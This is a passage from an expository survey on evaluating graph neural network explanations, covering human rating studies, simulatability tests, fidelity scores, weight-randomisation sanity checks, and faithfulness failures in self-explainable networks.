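A random explanation of the same size is a useful control because it shows how many points a picture gets just for looking like an explanation. If random patches average 5 out of 10 and an explainer averages 6, most of the explainer's score doesn't come from choosing the right patches. A second control could highlight what people expect to see, such as every nitro group in a set of molecules, without running the network. If this control scores as high as the best explainer, raters are giving high scores to explanations that match familiar chemistry.

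The study should also include wrong predictions. Vu and Thai used only correct ones, so users could work out for themselves why the image showed that digit and assume the network had the same reasons. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran studies of image explanations with nearly 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for one image, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the images showed birds that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the researchers hid the class names so that people could not rely on what they already knew.

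Researchers should also report how far the raters agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who each approve 80% of explanations will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 76% of the explanations, kappa is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25, which is low. A low value means that a different group of raters could easily produce a different ranking. A high value means that the raters share a standard, but they may all share the same mistaken belief about the network.

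### Predicting the network's output

Researchers can ask people to predict what the model will do instead of asking for an opinion. A prediction is right or wrong whatever the rater thinks of the explanation. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the input.

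Hase and Bansal ran both tests with 32 students, using film reviews and a table of personal data used to predict income. The students first made predictions without explanations, to give a baseline. In the forward test, the explained examples differed from the test examples, because some explanations reveal the model's output. Hase and Bansal also balanced right and wrong model predictions, so that students could not do well just by guessing the true label.

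Only two effects were clear. LIME, which approximates the model with a simple formula around one input, raised accuracy on the tabular data by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. A method that compares the input with a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 10 points, give or take 9. These intervals are wide, so some of the other methods may also have helped without the study detecting it.

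The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether an explanation helped. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A link is still possible, but this result gives little reason to use ratings in place of the test.

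For graphs, a researcher could show a rater 4-nitrotoluene, the prediction "mutagenic" and one explainer's picture, then replace the nitro group with hydrogen and ask what the network predicts for the new molecule. But a chemist could answer "not mutagenic" without looking at the picture, so the test also needs alterations where the network's prediction differs from what chemistry suggests, like the ones McCloskey and colleagues found for their ADRB2 network. About half the alterations should change the prediction, and some raters should see a random explanation or none. Practice rounds with feedback would also help, since accuracy in González and colleagues' study rose over roughly the first 15 examples.

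Because such tests are slow and expensive, some researchers now have language models make the predictions instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can make these predictions without using the explanations. Like the chemist, a language model could use background chemistry to predict the effect of removing a nitro group, so tests with language models need the same controls.

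### What ratings can establish

Ratings are the right tool for questions about people, such as whether readers understand a picture, whether they prefer text, and whether chemists find the highlighted atoms sensible. *GnnXemplar* used ratings well because it kept the explanation the same and changed only its form. Ratings can also reveal that people find an explanation convincing when the prediction is wrong, as in Kim and colleagues' study.

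Prediction tasks depend more directly on the network, because its actual output determines which answers are right. But they still measure how useful an explanation is, and only for the alterations tested. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical punctuation-highlighting system could help people do well on such a task and still be unfaithful.

Vu and Thai therefore claim more than their scores support. The scores show only that ten users found PGM-Explainer's patches to be more sensible reasons for recognising 48 digits, all correctly classified by the network, than the patches from two other methods.

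## Checking the pictures with scores that need no ground truth

Raters cannot see which edges a network used, but researchers can test an explanation by changing the graph and running the network again. If removing the highlighted part barely changes the prediction, the network may not have depended on it, however sensible the picture looks. Fidelity scores measure how much the prediction changes. They require only the target model, the graph and the explanation, so researchers can calculate them for real-world graphs.

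### Removing the explanation and keeping it alone

The two basic scores are

$$\text{Fid}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S) \qquad\qquad \text{Fid}^- = f(G) - f(S)$$

G is the full graph, S is the highlighted part, and G∖S is what remains without it. f is the probability the network gives to the class it predicted for the full graph. A high Fid+ suggests that S is necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid− suggests that S is sufficient. *BAGEL* uses the same formulas but calls them "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency", so a low "sufficiency" there is a good result.

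Suppose a network predicts with probability 0.95 that a molecule with 20 bonds is mutagenic. One explainer highlights the six bonds of a carbon ring, while another highlights six bonds scattered across the molecule.

| | Tidy ring | Scattered bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the highlighted bonds | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Probability with only the highlighted bonds | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Fid+ (higher is better) | 0.05 | 0.65 |
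| Fid− (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The scattered bonds do better on both scores, though a chemist would probably prefer the ring. *GraphFramEx* combines these scores into a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which is low whenever either part is low. The ring gets 0.09 and the scattered bonds get 0.78.

Some papers count changes of label instead of changes in probability. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* defines the probability of necessity as the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, and the probability of sufficiency as the share that stay the same when only the explanation is kept. With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.92 both mean "mutagenic", so both pictures count as sufficient and the score doesn't show the large difference between them.

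### Why the explanations must be the same size

An explanation that highlights the whole graph has a Fid− of 0, and a larger explanation usually has a higher Fid+ because removing it destroys more of the graph. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of equal sparsity. In the example, each picture leaves out 14 of the 20 bonds, a sparsity of 0.7.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* shows how much an explanation's size can affect its score. On molecules, keeping only GNNExplainer's 15-edge explanations preserved 97% of predictions, while keeping only CF-GNNExplainer's, which averaged about eight edges, preserved 7%. Part of this gap comes from the methods' aims, since CF-GNNExplainer looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction. Removing its explanations changed 96% of predictions, compared with 72% for GNNExplainer's, even though its explanations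 were smaller.

*GraphFramEx* keeps the top ten edges for every method, while *BAGEL* averages the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each explanation. Keeping the same number of edges for every method can still mislead if a method scores only a few. SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer give most edges a score of zero, so keeping half the graph would fill their explanations with arbitrary edges. *GInX-Eval* therefore recommends comparing methods at a size no larger than the smallest explanation any of them produces.

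### Unfamiliar graphs and duplicate evidence

The network was trained on whole molecules, and a bare ring or a molecule with six bonds missing may be unlike anything in its training data. The network's output for such an out-of-distribution graph can be erratic. The ring's 0.55 could mean that the ring contributes little, or that the network's output for a ring by itself is unreliable.

*GInX-Eval* illustrates this with MUTAG. The network's internal numbers for fragments of toxic molecules were closer to those for non-toxic molecules, so it classified valid toxic fragments as non-toxic. The paper also scored three artificial explainers, which highlighted the ground truth, reversed it, or chose edges at random. The reversed explanation had by far the best fidelity on graphs made from handwritten digits, as did the random one on BA-2Motifs. These results could mean that the cut graphs misled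 the network or that the network had not learned the expected rule, and fidelity alone can't distinguish the two.

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, also found that random edges did surprisingly well, with the best score on most of their nine real-world datasets. They made small changes to a node's features and connections, and measured how far the network's predictions moved when the network could use only the parts the explanation had selected.

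Part of the reason may be that edge explanations leave the node's own features intact. On a graph of credit customers, GNNExplainer had an error of 0.021, no better than random edges at 0.020. Gradient saliency had a higher error, 0.092, but it selected features, not edges. It was slightly better than the appropriate control, random features, which had an error of 0.098.

Duplicate evidence causes a different problem, which Faber and colleagues raised along with their criticisms of planted motifs. Chaszczewicz explains that if either of two motifs is enough for a class and a graph contains both, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so that motif looks unimportant when scored.

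For example, a network might need just one nitro group to predict "mutagenic". For a molecule with two, the probability could be 0.95 for the full graph, 0.94 with one group removed, and 0.10 with both removed. Each group has a Fid+ of only 0.01, although together they account for almost the entire prediction. Fid− handles this case better, because either group alone would preserve the prediction if the fragment were not too unfamiliar to the network. Fid− has the opposite weakness when the network needs two parts together, because neither part alone preserves the prediction even though both are necessary.

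### Removing edges at random

One way to keep the altered graphs closer to the training data is to remove less from them. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, describe a family of scores called robust fidelity that does this. The procedure for each explanation is:

1. For the robust version of Fid+, delete a random subset of the highlighted edges. For the robust version of Fid−, delete a random subset of the other edges.
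2. Run the network on the altered graph and record how far the probability moves.
3. Repeat with new random subsets and average the results.

If each of the ring's six bonds has a 30% chance of deletion, the altered molecule loses about two bonds on average instead of six. Most of the molecule stays in place, so the model's output is easier to interpret. But even one missing bond can make a molecule chemically impossible, and the deletion rate is another setting that can affect the ranking. Random deletion also doesn't solve the problem of duplicate evidence, because if an explanation highlights one of two nitro groups, the other remains intact in every sample.

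### Randomising the rest of the input

Funke and colleagues keep all the nodes and edges but randomise the features outside the explanation. Their score, RDT-fidelity, takes its name from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much of a message one can discard and still reconstruct it well enough. Here, the explanation is the part of the message that survives:

$$\mathcal F(S)=\mathbb E_Z\Big[\mathbb 1\big\{\Phi(X)=\Phi\big(X\odot M+Z\odot(1-M)\big)\big\}\Big]$$

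X is the table of node features and Φ is the predicted label. M is 1 for selected entries and 0 for the rest, and Z contains random replacements drawn from the values each feature takes in the dataset. The expression in braces is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. In practice, Funke and colleagues average over 100 random samples.

An adaptation of their toy example shows why this is stricter than setting everything else to zero. Four nodes each hold a whole number from −2 to 3, and the network predicts class 1 if the numbers add up to at least 0. If an explanation selects two nodes whose numbers total 1, setting the other two to zero preserves the prediction. But if the other two take random values, the total of all four falls below zero in 6 of the 36 possible combinations, which changes the prediction, so the RDT-fidelity is 30/36, or 0.83. If the selected nodes total 4,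 the RDT-fidelity is 1, because the other two can never bring the total below zero.

Even an explanation that selects nothing scores 0.76 here, because most random combinations also give class 1. The 0.83 is therefore only a small improvement. An empty explanation is a useful baseline, and Funke and colleagues included one in their experiments. For one network on the citation graph Cora, the results were:

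| Explainer | RDT-fidelity |
|---|---|
| Zorro | 0.97 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.84 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 |
| PGExplainer | 0.50 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.15 |
| Empty explanation | 0.15 |

Gradient saliency scored within 0.02 of the empty explanation for all twelve combinations of dataset and network. Zorro's lead is less informative, because Zorro builds each explanation by repeatedly adding the node or feature that most increases this score. The gradient scores may also be low partly because the masks are soft. If a mask gives every feature a small weight, random values replace most of the information, even if the method ranks the features well.

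*BAGEL* recommends drawing replacements from the dataset so that the altered inputs stay in distribution. However, replacements that are realistic individually may be unrealistic together. In the ethanol example, carbon has the features (1, 0) and oxygen has (0, 1), so drawing each number separately can produce (1, 1), an atom that is both. RDT-fidelity also leaves the edges unchanged, so it can't directly test whether a particular bond mattered.

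### Retraining the network on the cut graphs

*GInX-Eval* takes a different approach and trains the network on the altered graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar.

1. Run the explainer on every graph and rank the edges by importance.
2. Remove the top 10% of the edges from the training and test graphs.
3. Fine-tune the trained network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
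5. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

The GInX score is 1 minus the test accuracy, so a higher score means the missing edges carried information the network could not replace. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to accuracy lost in the early steps, which happens when the explainer ranks the most informative edges first.

*GInX-Eval* tested the procedure on synthetic graphs that contain either a house or a grid. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when the reversed explainer removed irrelevant edges first, so damaging the graphs was enough to cause errors. With fine-tuning, removing irrelevant edges first no longer lowered accuracy, but removing the house or grid still lowered it sharply.

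The paper then compared explainers on six datasets. According to its overview of the results, random removal took out more informative edges than five explainers did:

- GradCAM, which combines gradients with the network's internal numbers
- Integrated Gradients
- Occlusion, which removes each edge in turn and measures the effect
- PGExplainer
- RCExplainer, which also trains a second model to generate explanations

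A later part of the paper is less critical of PGExplainer and RCExplainer. It says that both find informative edges and criticises only the order in which they rank them. The evidence against the other three is more consistent.

However, random edges were a surprisingly strong baseline. On every dataset with known explanations except Benzene, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the ground truth did. Scoring no better than random is therefore weaker evidence against an explainer than it sounds, because even a perfect explainer would barely have done better. Accuracy also held up well when edges were missing. On MUTAG, it was still 85% after half the edges were removed at random, which suggests that many edges carry duplicate information.

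Retraining can also give a correct explanation a low score. Suppose a network relies on nitro groups, and most molecules with a nitro group also contain chlorine. If an explainer correctly highlights the nitro groups and they are removed, the retrained network can learn to use chlorine instead, so its accuracy hardly falls. The GInX score measures whether edges carry irreplaceable information about the labels, which is different from whether the original network used them. It also evaluates an explainer across a whole dataset, so it can't settle a dispute about a single picture.

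### The comparison on ten real datasets

*GraphFramEx* applied Fid+ and Fid− to node classification on ten real-world graphs: citation networks, university web pages, Facebook pages, Wikipedia articles and film actors. It compared twelve methods, including simple baselines, and averaged their characterization scores over four settings. The settings differed in the label used for the score (predicted or true) and the type of explanation mask (soft or hard).

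Gradient saliency ranked first overall and was also one of the fastest methods. Occlusion did better at explaining the network's own predictions with a hard mask, but it took about 10,000 times as long.

Most methods found sufficient explanations, but few found necessary ones. Only saliency, Occlusion and a baseline called Distance had a Fid+ above 0.6 in any setting. Distance highlights the edges nearest to the target node without using the GNN. It can do well because removing those edges may cut the node off from the rest of the graph, whichever neighbour the prediction depended on. Similarly, sufficiency may be easy to achieve because a node's own features can be enough to classify it.

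*GraphFramEx* also scored explanations of correct and incorrect predictions separately on five of the datasets. Most explainers did worse on the incorrect predictions, and only saliency still explained them well. A study that mixes the two groups may therefore favour saliency more as the network's error rate rises.

The same study also tested the explainers on a new dataset, a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, where 1.5% of the transactions were fraudulent. GNNExplainer, rather than the overall winner, was by far the best at explaining correctly detected fraud. The study suggests this is because GNNExplainer scores edges and features separately, while saliency derives its edge scores from the features.

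### Agreement with known explanations

Necessity and sufficiency scores might stand in for a missing ground truth if they agree with known explanations. In the comparison mentioned earlier, from *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, the harmonic mean of the two scores ranked the explainers in the same order as their F1 scores against the expected explanation, with a Kendall's tau of 1.00 on both synthetic datasets and on the molecules. Agreement with the ranking by accuracy was lower on two of the three datasets, with a tau of 0.66.

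These correlations rest on only four explainers per dataset. Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Three matches are more convincing than one, but all three involve the same four methods. The same paper introduced one of them, CF², which searches directly for necessary and sufficient explanations. CF² came first on both measures every time.

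The choice of molecules also made agreement more likely. The researchers kept only the 2,301 that fitted one rule, that a benzene ring with a nitro group makes a molecule mutagenic. The network was 98% accurate on this filtered set, so it had probably learned something close to the rule. On unfiltered data, a network could rely on something else, and a score that correctly reflected this would disagree with the expected explanation.

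*GInX-Eval* found much less agreement between fidelity and the ground truth. On every dataset with known explanations except Benzene, the ground truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 for faithfulness. The correlation therefore supports using these scores under favourable conditions, but does not show that they identify the right explanation on real-world graphs. Researchers have also tested such scores more directly, on explanations they knew to be unfaithful.

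### Different winners in different benchmarks

With so many ways to measure faithfulness, it is not surprising that benchmarks disagree about which explainer is best:

| Benchmark | Data | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GraphFramEx* | Ten real graphs | Fid+ and Fid− combined | Gradient saliency |
| *GraphFramEx* | eBay transactions | Fid+ and Fid− combined | GNNExplainer |
| *BAGEL* | Three citation networks | RDT-fidelity | Zorro |
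| *BAGEL* | Film reviews | Fid− | GradCAM |
| *GInX-Eval* | Six graph-classification datasets | GInX and EdgeRank | GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and two others |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Nine real datasets | Prediction error | Random edges, on most datasets |

Chaszczewicz also reports that the survey by Yuan and colleagues found SubgraphX clearly and consistently best on real datasets, while a study of malware favoured gradient-based methods.

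Some of these disagreements come from differences in the data, networks and methods included. But rankings can also reverse within one benchmark. In *BAGEL*, GNNExplainer had a much higher RDT-fidelity than gradient saliency on all three citation networks. On film reviews, with the same type of network that produced the Cora results above, saliency had a Fid+ of 0.39 and a Fid− of 0.02. GNNExplainer had a Fid+ of −0.01, meaning that removing its explanation slightly increased the predicted probability, and a Fid− of 0.56.

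*BAGEL* attributes this to the film-review test using only GNNExplainer's node scores, which the method learns together with its feature scores. A method that does well when a researcher uses its full output can do badly when the figure shows only part of it. A ranking therefore helps a researcher choose an explainer only if the benchmark used a similar task, a similar network and the same kind of explanation.

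### How the scores differ, and what they miss

Azzolin and colleagues provide a framework that makes these differences easier to see. Each score is an average change in the network's output, and the researcher chooses how to measure the change and which alterations to allow. They prove that, for some networks and graphs, changing the set of alterations can move an explanation's score across the entire possible range. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports both choices.

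They also tested this on three networks that select their own explanatory subgraphs. When the alterations could replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph, LECI scored 81 on sufficiency and GSAT scored 78. When the alterations only removed edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weaker evidence than the proof.

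Their more practical finding is that Fid+ and its robust version do not penalise irrelevant edges. Suppose ten nodes form a row and a one-layer network classifies the first. Only the edge to the second node can affect the prediction. One explainer highlights just that edge, and another highlights all nine. Removing either explanation cuts the first node off from its only neighbour, so both have the same Fid+. The robust version does not distinguish them either, because the important edge has the same chance of deletion however many others are highlighted.

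Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting the same number of edges from every explanation, with the number based on the average size of the graphs in the dataset. If the number is one, the deletion always removes the important edge from the first explanation, but only one time in nine from the second. In their experiment with GSAT, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% changed robust Fid+ only slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34. The new score offers some protection against oversized explanations, but it uses the same cut graphs, so it still has the out-of-distribution problem.

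Azzolin and colleagues also prove a limit on how faithful a small picture can be. An explanation is strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output. Some networks are injective, meaning that different inputs always lead to different internal numbers, and for these networks a strictly faithful explanation is completely uninformative. A useful picture of such a network has to leave out something that affects the output slightly, so researchers need to decide how much change they will accept. Networks that select a subgraph before making a prediction can avoid this limit.

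### Scoring explanations by performance on new kinds of data

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) test explanations on unfamiliar data in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that if an explanation identifies the true cause of a label, a network that concentrates on that cause should also perform well on new kinds of graphs.

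They first divide a dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary network on one part. An explainer then identifies the important nodes. The researchers train a second network with a penalty for being sensitive to the other nodes, and test both networks on the remaining three parts. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative improvement:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{guided network's performance} - \text{ordinary network's performance}}{\text{ordinary network's performance}} \times 100\%$$

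If the ordinary network scores 0.70 on the other parts and the guided one scores 0.77, the EGS is 10%. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested 11,200 models, using eight explainers and four network designs. They report that the score stayed stable across designs and types of shift.

Unlike the other scores, EGS measures whether an explanation matches the labelling rule. This is useful to a chemist who wants to know what makes molecules toxic. But if a network relies on chlorine as a shortcut, a faithful explanation will highlight chlorine, and guiding a second network towards chlorine should hurt its performance on molecules where the shortcut fails. A program that highlighted the true cause without running the first network would score higher. A high EGS therefore supports the explanation as a hypothesis about chemistry, but a low EGS does not show that the explanation misrepresents the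 network.

### When the picture and the score disagree

In the earlier example, the scattered bonds score better than the tidy ring, but a few more runs of the network can show whether to trust those scores.

The ring's Fid+ could be low because another part of the molecule provides the same evidence. If the molecule has a second ring, the researcher can remove both. A fall in the predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.20 would suggest that the network uses rings and that the picture shows only half of the evidence. If the probability stayed near 0.90, the ring would probably be a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

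The scattered bonds' Fid+ may be high because removing six bonds in different places can break the molecule into many pieces. A suitable control is to remove each of 100 random sets of six bonds in turn, using only sets that leave the same number of pieces. If the average probability after these removals is about 0.35, the explainer's 0.30 is unremarkable. If it is 0.85, the network depends much more on the explainer's bonds than on others.

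The scattered bonds' low Fid− needs a control too, because the network may predict "mutagenic" by default. If it gives a probability of 0.90 with every bond removed, the 0.92 it gives with only the scattered bonds is weak evidence that they matter. The ring's 0.55 would then be more interesting, because adding the ring would have lowered the probability from 0.90.

If the scattered bonds still stand out after these controls, the score is better evidence about the network than the picture's appearance is. The chemist may be right about what causes mutations while the network relies on something else. The researcher can then look for the same bonds in other molecules and replace the atoms around them to make valid compounds, which avoids cutting the graph. If the controls erase the difference, neither picture has good support, and tidiness is not a reason to prefer one.

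## Testing whether a convincing explanation reflects the model

The controls for the tidy ring and the scattered bonds changed the graph, not the network. Researchers can also change the network and check whether the explanation changes accordingly, or use a network whose behaviour they already know and check whether the explanation matches it. If an explainer gives the same explanation for a trained and an untrained network, that explanation can't show what the trained network learned.

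### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests of whether explanations of image predictions reflect the model. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the explanations before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The new network reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising the shuffled labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images. If an explanation of this network's prediction for a handwritten zero still traces the zero, the explanation can't be showing how a network recognises zeros.

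Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. In the molecular benchmark B-XAIC, Guided Backpropagation located the relevant atoms slightly better than plain gradients did, so researchers can't rule out this problem just because an explanation closely matches the expected answer.

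With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it, were soon scrambled. The outline remains because the method multiplies a gradient by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a network multiplies them by the random weights 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.6. The gradients are the weights, which look like noise. Multiplying them by the pixels gives 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.6. A drawing of their absolute values highlights only the two bright pixels, although the network has learned nothing. The same can happen on a graph if only some nodes have nonzero features.

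### What a failed test means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that these failures may come from the choice of images rather than the methods. In the usual dataset of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit on a blank background. An untrained network may already respond more to the digit than to the background, so accurate explanations of the trained and untrained networks could both highlight the digit and look the same.

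The researchers designed tasks where the trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, some of the digit images contained a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed clearly from those for an untrained network. Plain gradients did equally well. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but the researchers knew what a correct map should show because they had designed the tasks.

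Chaszczewicz concludes from this that a failed test shows that, for one combination of method, network and task, the network's design is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. It does not show that the method generally ignores the weights. Still, this is a serious problem for anyone judging pictures from that task, because they could not tell a trained network from an untrained one.

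The measurement can mislead too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that randomising the top layers barely affects some of the network's activity, so a clean explanation should still partly resemble the original. A noisy explanation can score better just because its noise is different each time.

Passing is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the picture depends on the weights, not that it does so in the right way. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator and then highlighted random edges would pass. Yona and Greenfeld also warn that the test may be too weak to rank methods, since both methods they tested passed the modified version.

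### Randomising graph networks

Liu and colleagues tried a limited version on graphs, randomising only the last layer. They compared the explanations before and after using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of all parts in the two explanations that appear in both. Their method's explanations changed little as long as the prediction stayed the same, and they counted this as a pass. This is partly a test of stability, whereas Adebayo and colleagues were looking for change. Randomising only the last layer also left the earlier layers as they were trained.

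*GNN-VIEW* (2026) describes a stricter test on a graph-based model of the Earth system. It randomises all the weights at once, using five seeds. For a case involving Hurricane Laura, the randomised models' explanations always resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's. The resemblance among the randomised models is a useful baseline because it must come from the input, the network's design or the explainer. The test uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation because most scores are almost zero, which would make the rankings look misleadingly similar.

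When an explainer highlights subgraphs, a researcher can compare the pictures for the trained and untrained networks by counting the edges they share. Suppose each picture highlights six of a molecule's 20 bonds. Two random choices of six would share 1.8 bonds on average. If the two pictures shared five, their Jaccard distance would be 1 − 5/7 = 0.29, and the explanation would come mostly from the molecule and the explainer. If they shared only two, the distance would be 0.8.

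Yona and Greenfeld's approach also works for molecules. A researcher could train one network to detect nitro groups and another to detect chlorine, then explain each network's prediction for a molecule that contains both. If the nitro group stands out in both pictures, the explainer may be highlighting it for reasons unrelated to the network.

For the second test, a researcher could shuffle the labels of the training molecules, as Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues did, and directly compare the pictures from the network trained on shuffled labels with those from the network trained on the real ones. This test doesn't require a planted rule.

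### New seeds and architectures

A picture that depends on the network may still depend on accidents of training or of the explainer's search. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, studied this for GNNExplainer. They trained networks to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. In one kind, the edges were placed at random. The other kind were Barabási–Albert graphs, which have a few hubs. Each node had four features:

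- its degree
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected to each other
- its core number, which indicates whether it belongs to a densely connected part of the graph

The researchers used three model designs, GCN, GAT and GIN, with one to four layers. They then repeated the experiment with a different number of internal values per node and with a new random seed. Every model was 100% accurate, but GNNExplainer's feature scores varied with each of these choices. Only the clustering coefficient had a consistently low score. The scores also varied when the models distinguished, with perfect accuracy, three kinds of randomised copies of real networks, such as US airports and the internet.

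The researchers compared feature scores rather than highlighted subgraphs because the random graphs contain no characteristic subgraph. The study therefore shows that GNNExplainer's feature scores can be unstable, but not how much its highlighted subgraphs would vary.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to be the most important feature, because its distribution is the main difference between the two kinds of graph. GNNExplainer often gave the neighbours' average degree or the core number an equal or higher score, which they count against the method. But another feature may have been more useful to the networks, because both kinds of graph have the same average number of links per node and the networks average over all nodes before making a prediction.

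In a smaller example, a five-node star and a five-node row each have four edges, so the average degree is 1.6 in both. The neighbours' average degree, averaged over all nodes, is 3.4 in the star and 1.8 in the row. A network that averages over nodes can easily separate the two graphs using the neighbours' average degree, but the average degree doesn't help.

The effect of the seed has two possible causes, as the researchers acknowledge. The new seed may have produced a network that relies on different features, or GNNExplainer may have settled on a different mask. A better design would vary one thing at a time:

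1. Keep one trained network and run the explainer on it ten times with different seeds.
2. Train ten networks with different seeds and repeat the ten runs for each.

If the pictures differ for a single network, the explainer is unstable. If they agree for each network but differ between networks, the explainer may be correctly showing that the networks learned different rules, as GESN and GIN did on BA-2Motifs. Altering the graphs and checking each network's predictions can then show whether the rules differ.

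Stable pictures can still be wrong, since a program that highlighted every nitro group without running the network would be perfectly stable.

### Explaining an explanation

A self-explainable network selects an explanatory subgraph and predicts from it, so it needs no separate explainer. A researcher can also check this kind of network for consistency by giving the subgraph back to it and seeing whether it selects the same edges again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why the network often selects different edges. Earlier work had found this self-inconsistency in all four of the main types of self-explainable network that the paper examines.

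Message passing is the direct cause of the changes in edge scores. The network scores an edge using the numbers it computes for the nodes at its ends. Weakening or removing the surrounding edges changes those numbers, so the edge's score can change even when the network's weights don't. On BA-2Motifs, the changes mostly affected edges outside the planted motif. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network gives some edges a stable signal that they are important or unimportant, while the scores of others depend mainly on their surroundings.

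In one network, increasing the penalty on explanation size made even the motif's edges more sensitive to their surroundings. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

Tai and colleagues use the instability to adjust the scores. If an edge scores m₁ the first time and m₂ the second, its new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m_1-m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

where η controls the strength of the correction. Suppose η is 1, a motif edge scores 0.8 both times, and another edge scores 0.9 and then 0.5. The motif edge keeps its score of 0.8, while the other falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The motif edge now ranks first.

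This correction improved the match with the expected explanation for all four types of network on all four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4–6% to the computing time. But its effect on Fid− was mixed. For GAT on Mutagenicity, the match improved from 91.7% to 93.1%, while Fid−, which should be low, rose from 0.37% to 1.22%. The correction makes explanations more plausible, but the unstable edges may have contributed to the original prediction, because an edge with a first score of 0.9 carried messages at 90% strength, whatever score it got the second time.

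An inconsistent explanation is a reason to investigate. A consistent one shows that the selection doesn't depend heavily on the parts left out, but a network can select the same node twice without basing its prediction on that node, as the next example shows.

### An accurate network that highlights irrelevant nodes

Self-explainable networks seem faithful by design because the final prediction depends only on the selected subgraph. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) reports limitations in several of these networks and in the scores used to evaluate them. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic failure, in which the explanation is unrelated to how the network computed the label.

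A self-explainable network has two parts. An extractor e selects a subgraph from the graph G, and a classifier g turns the selection into a prediction:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

In Azzolin and colleagues' example, each graph contains red and blue nodes connected at random. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, both unconnected to anything else. Since they are in every graph, their presence can't indicate the label. Now suppose the network works as follows:

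- The extractor selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node if there are more blue.
- The classifier predicts 0 if it receives green, 1 if it receives violet, and gives each label a probability of 0.5 if it receives anything else.

For a graph with three red and five blue nodes, the extractor selects the violet node and the classifier correctly predicts 1. The extractor has already counted the red and blue nodes, and it uses the violet node to pass the answer to the classifier. The network is right every time, but its explanation shows only what the classifier received. It never includes the red or blue nodes, whose counts determined the extractor's choice.

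Green and violet form what Azzolin and colleagues call an anchor set, a set with one node for each label, all of which appear in every graph. Their theorem covers five types of self-explainable network, including GSAT, CAL and SMGNN. It assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that the extractor makes clear in-or-out choices and always selects something. If an anchor set exists, a network that uses it as a code for the labels can achieve the lowest possible expected loss on the training objective. The penalties meant to keep explanations small do not prevent this, because an explanation cannot be smaller than a single node.

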